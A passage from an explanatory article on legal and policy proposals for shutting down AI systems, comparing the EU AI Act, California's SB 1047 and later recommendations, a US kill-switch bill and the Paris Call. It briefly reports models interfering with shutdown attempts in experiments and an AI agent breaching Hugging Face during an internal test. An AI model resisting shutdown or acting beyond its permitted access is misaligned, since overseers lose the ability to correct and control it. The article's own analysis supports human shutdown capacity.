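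In May, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised standards were published and, to avoid liability, to take account of the state of science and technology. The Omnibus has since required the Commission to request further standards "without undue delay" to help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product law together, but it sets no date for completing them (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Until machinery has its own standards for high-risk AI, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards, once they exist, to show that they meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

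The Commission's guidelines come in two parts. One covers which systems count as high-risk, and the AI Act scheduled it for February 2026. A provider can use it to determine whether it needs a stop control, but not how to design one. Design belongs in the other part, on Articles 8 to 15, which appears not to have been published yet. For now, a provider has to borrow what it can from machine safety, test the result with the people who will use it, and document why it chose that way of stopping the system.

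## Proposals to shut down the most advanced AI models

Several governments and AI companies have proposed ways to shut down frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These proposals are much closer to the popular idea of a kill switch than Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act is, but as of early December 2026 none is binding law. The closest measure in force in the EU is another part of the AI Act, which lets the European Commission tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

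Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complain that lawmakers want kill switches while leaving it unclear who would trigger them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The answers vary a good deal between measures:

| Measure | What stops | Who decides | Trigger | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Development or release of a model | The company | Risks above the company's own threshold | Voluntary |
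| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Training, and all copies the developer controls | The developer | Conditions in the developer's safety plan | None (vetoed) |
| Dario Amodei's call, June 2026 | Dangerous AI | A public authority | A threat to the public | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US bill, July 2026 | The largest commercial AI systems | Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident | None unless Congress passes it |
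| Call for Control, September 2026 | Nothing specified | Nobody specified | None | Voluntary |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Model operations the developer controls | The developer | None specified | Voluntary |
| California's recommendations, 18 November 2026 | AI models | The company, or the state if the company refuses | An emergency | None without new legislation |
| AI Act, Article 93 | A model's availability on the EU market | European Commission | Where "necessary and appropriate" | Binding |

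### Two precedents from 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The promise concerns a company's decision whether to go ahead and does not require any mechanism for halting a model in use, so some news outlets stretched the term when they called it a kill switch. A company that took the promise seriously would presumably stop offering a model that turned out to be too dangerous, but each company chose its own thresholds.

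The California bill SB 1047 came closer to requiring a real kill switch. It applied to models that took very large amounts of computing power and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model and any modified versions that the developer controlled. The developer also had to describe in advance when it would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether one might disrupt critical infrastructure.

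Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to *California's AI contradiction*, an article by the US think tank R Street, he objected in his veto message to strict standards for even "the most basic functions" of AI systems, regardless of where people use them. The AI Act's stop-button rule largely avoids that objection because it depends on what a system is for, but a shutdown duty for frontier models can't easily do so because it is meant to ensure that the model can be stopped whatever its customers are doing with it.

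### Shutdown powers for governments

Rundschau Online's *KI-Chef fordert staatliche Eingriffsrechte* reports that in June 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for an authority with the power to switch off threatening "KI-Anwendungen" (AI applications). The term suggests individual products, though most of the later proposals concern the underlying models or very large systems. Amodei's statement has no legal force, but it is notable because his own company would be subject to such orders.

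The following month, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Department of Commerce and intelligence officials. Many headlines treat this power to order a shutdown as the same thing as the duty to build a switch.

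Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that would apply only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train. A company offering such a system to others would be covered only if it had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a new system in its first year, however capable, unless officials treated it as a version of an older one. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. Fines could reach $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for each day that a company ignored an emergency order.

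Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill probably would not have covered this incident. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. In late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the end of the session.

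In September, California's governor asked two agencies to recommend by 16 November how the state could require a kill switch, an idea from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). His office described the goal as a potential "kill switch" for "rogue frontier models" (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*).

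Newsom published the recommendations on 18 November. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state's power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down.

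The recommendations would cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from the federal bill's 15 days to 48 hours. This may matter as much as the shutdown power, because an authority can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about. Under the 15-day limit, a shutdown order could come two weeks late.

None of these proposals is law in California yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's term ends in early January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with legislators to put "real shutdown authority into law".

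### The Call for Control and the Paris Call

Twenty-two political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement on 21 September, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish president's office. The signatories included Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz. They called on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also called on UN members to explore an international institution that could bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. They did not ask anyone to build or use a shutdown mechanism, despite the word "control" in the title.

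In a declaration agreed in Paris on 9 November, developers of frontier models commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The French presidency published the declaration as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it with a list of signatories as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The commitment also covers training and internal use, which makes it broader in that respect than the US bill. It would therefore apply to an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

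The clause gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of what a mechanism might do, so a company could argue that being able to restrict a model is enough. This resembles the dispute over "intervene" and "interrupt" in Article 14. The declaration also doesn't specify when a company must use the mechanism.

Press reports disagree about who signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, while ctsd counts eight states. The list published by the Government of the Netherlands has nine of each:

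- **Countries:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs and Domyn.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Stanciuc reports that it sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacks teeth. That criticism is fair of the shutdown clause, since the declaration sets no deadline for building the mechanisms and no penalty for a company that fails to build them. The signatories do promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but that adds little in countries that have no standard for shutting down a model.

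The ctsd page misdescribes the commitment as a promise of kill switches for "Hochrisiko-Modelle" (high-risk models). That phrase does not appear in the declaration, and it mixes the AI Act's high-risk category, which is based on how AI is used, with frontier models, which are distinguished by their capabilities.

The page goes further and claims that the Paris duties affect practically every operator of AI systems ("faktisch jeden Betreiber"), including a mid-sized manufacturer that uses AI for quality control. It links the declaration to Articles 10, 13 and 15 of the AI Act, but its legal overview leaves out Article 14, the one that mentions a stop button. A hurried reader could conclude that every business with AI now needs a kill switch, even though ctsd states elsewhere on the page that the declaration does not bind companies that merely use AI. The page's advice to list all AI components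 and check that each can be turned off is sensible, but the nine companies' promise does not require anyone else to do this.

### What the AI Act provides for general-purpose models

The AI Act has its own category for the most powerful models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds. Article 55 requires their providers to:

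- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Article 55 does not mention a stop button or a shutdown. A provider might decide, based on its own risk assessment, that it needs a shutdown mechanism to reduce a particular risk.

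Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. The code's safety and security chapter resembles the Seoul commitments more than a kill switch. A signatory decides in advance which systemic risks it will accept. If a model's risks turn out to be unacceptable, the company must take suitable measures before proceeding, which can include holding the model back, restricting it, or withdrawing or recalling it.

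Article 93 contains the power closest to a shutdown order. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may first open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million. The penalty for defying an emergency order under the US bill would reach that amount in under three weeks.

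Article 93 is a legal power over the market, not a technical switch. Commission officials have no access to the servers. They would issue a decision, the company's engineers would carry it out, and the company could challenge it in the EU courts. A provider might comply by blocking European customers while the model kept running for everyone else, and a withdrawal would not by itself end training elsewhere. This matters because most leading developers are outside Europe. Euronews' *Kann die EU KI wirklich bremsen, trotz von der Leyens Versprechen?* (2026) reports that sceptics pointed this out when von der Leyen promised European action on AI in September.

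It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve. The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" for AI systems, and those definitions don't fit models well. A recall could mean disabling access to a model on the developer's servers, but there is no practical way to get back copies that people have already downloaded.

### What a shutdown could achieve

A shutdown works best on a hosted model, one that runs only on computers controlled by its developer or the developer's partners. The developer stops answering requests, and customers lose access. Any cloud companies running copies have to stop them too. The model's parameters stay in storage, so the developer can restart it after a false alarm, but someone has to make sure nobody restarts it too soon. As with a recruitment tool, halting the model does not undo what it has already done, such as stealing passwords while acting as an agent.

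A developer can't shut down every copy of an open-weight model after releasing it. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model, the developer can delete its own copy and a platform such as Hugging Face can remove the files to prevent new downloads, but the 10,000 copies still work. A government could forbid companies to use them, though it would first have to find out who has them. ctsd makes this point about Mistral AI, which publishes open-weight models and signed the Paris Call, and criticises the declaration for ignoring the difference between open and closed models. That criticism goes too far, because the words "within their control" limit the promise to what a developer can stop. Another clause addresses the removal of safeguards and seeks to preserve the benefits of open-weight development.

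Shutting down a widely used model also causes harm. If 500 companies have built tools on it, all 500 tools fail at once. Some employers would only fall behind with job applications, but a hospital that depends on one of the tools might have to sort patients by hand with no warning. Slowing a model down or cutting off selected customers, which the US bill's wording seems to allow for, could therefore be more useful in many emergencies than a complete shutdown.

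In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so the shutdown mechanism should not depend on the model's cooperation.

### Why the capacity is still worth having

Being able to shut a model down is still useful despite these limits, though they weaken the case for relying on it. For a hosted model, a shutdown can reach nearly every copy and stop further harm while investigators work out what went wrong. The developer of an open-weight model holds every copy until release, so it can still stop if it discovers a dangerous capability before then. This is why the Paris commitment's extension to training and internal use is probably its most valuable part.

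In the declaration on Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, campaigners demand that human operators be able to shut down powerful AI systems promptly, and that nobody design such systems to resist it. The principle is hard to dispute, but applying it takes preparation. A company that has never rehearsed a shutdown would have to work out during an emergency which cloud partners to call, which customers to warn and who may give the order. California's proposal that developers demonstrate they can shut down their models would expose such gaps earlier, even if the state never ordered a shutdown.

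Deciding who should give the order is harder. The developer knows the model best but loses revenue for every hour it is offline. A government doesn't have that conflict of interest, but it may understand the problem less well, act on a false alarm or use the power against a company it dislikes. California's approach, in which the state steps in only if the company refuses to act, seems a reasonable compromise. A law based on it would need a clear definition of an emergency and a quick way to reverse a mistaken order, because hospitals and other users would suffer much of the harm while the courts decided.
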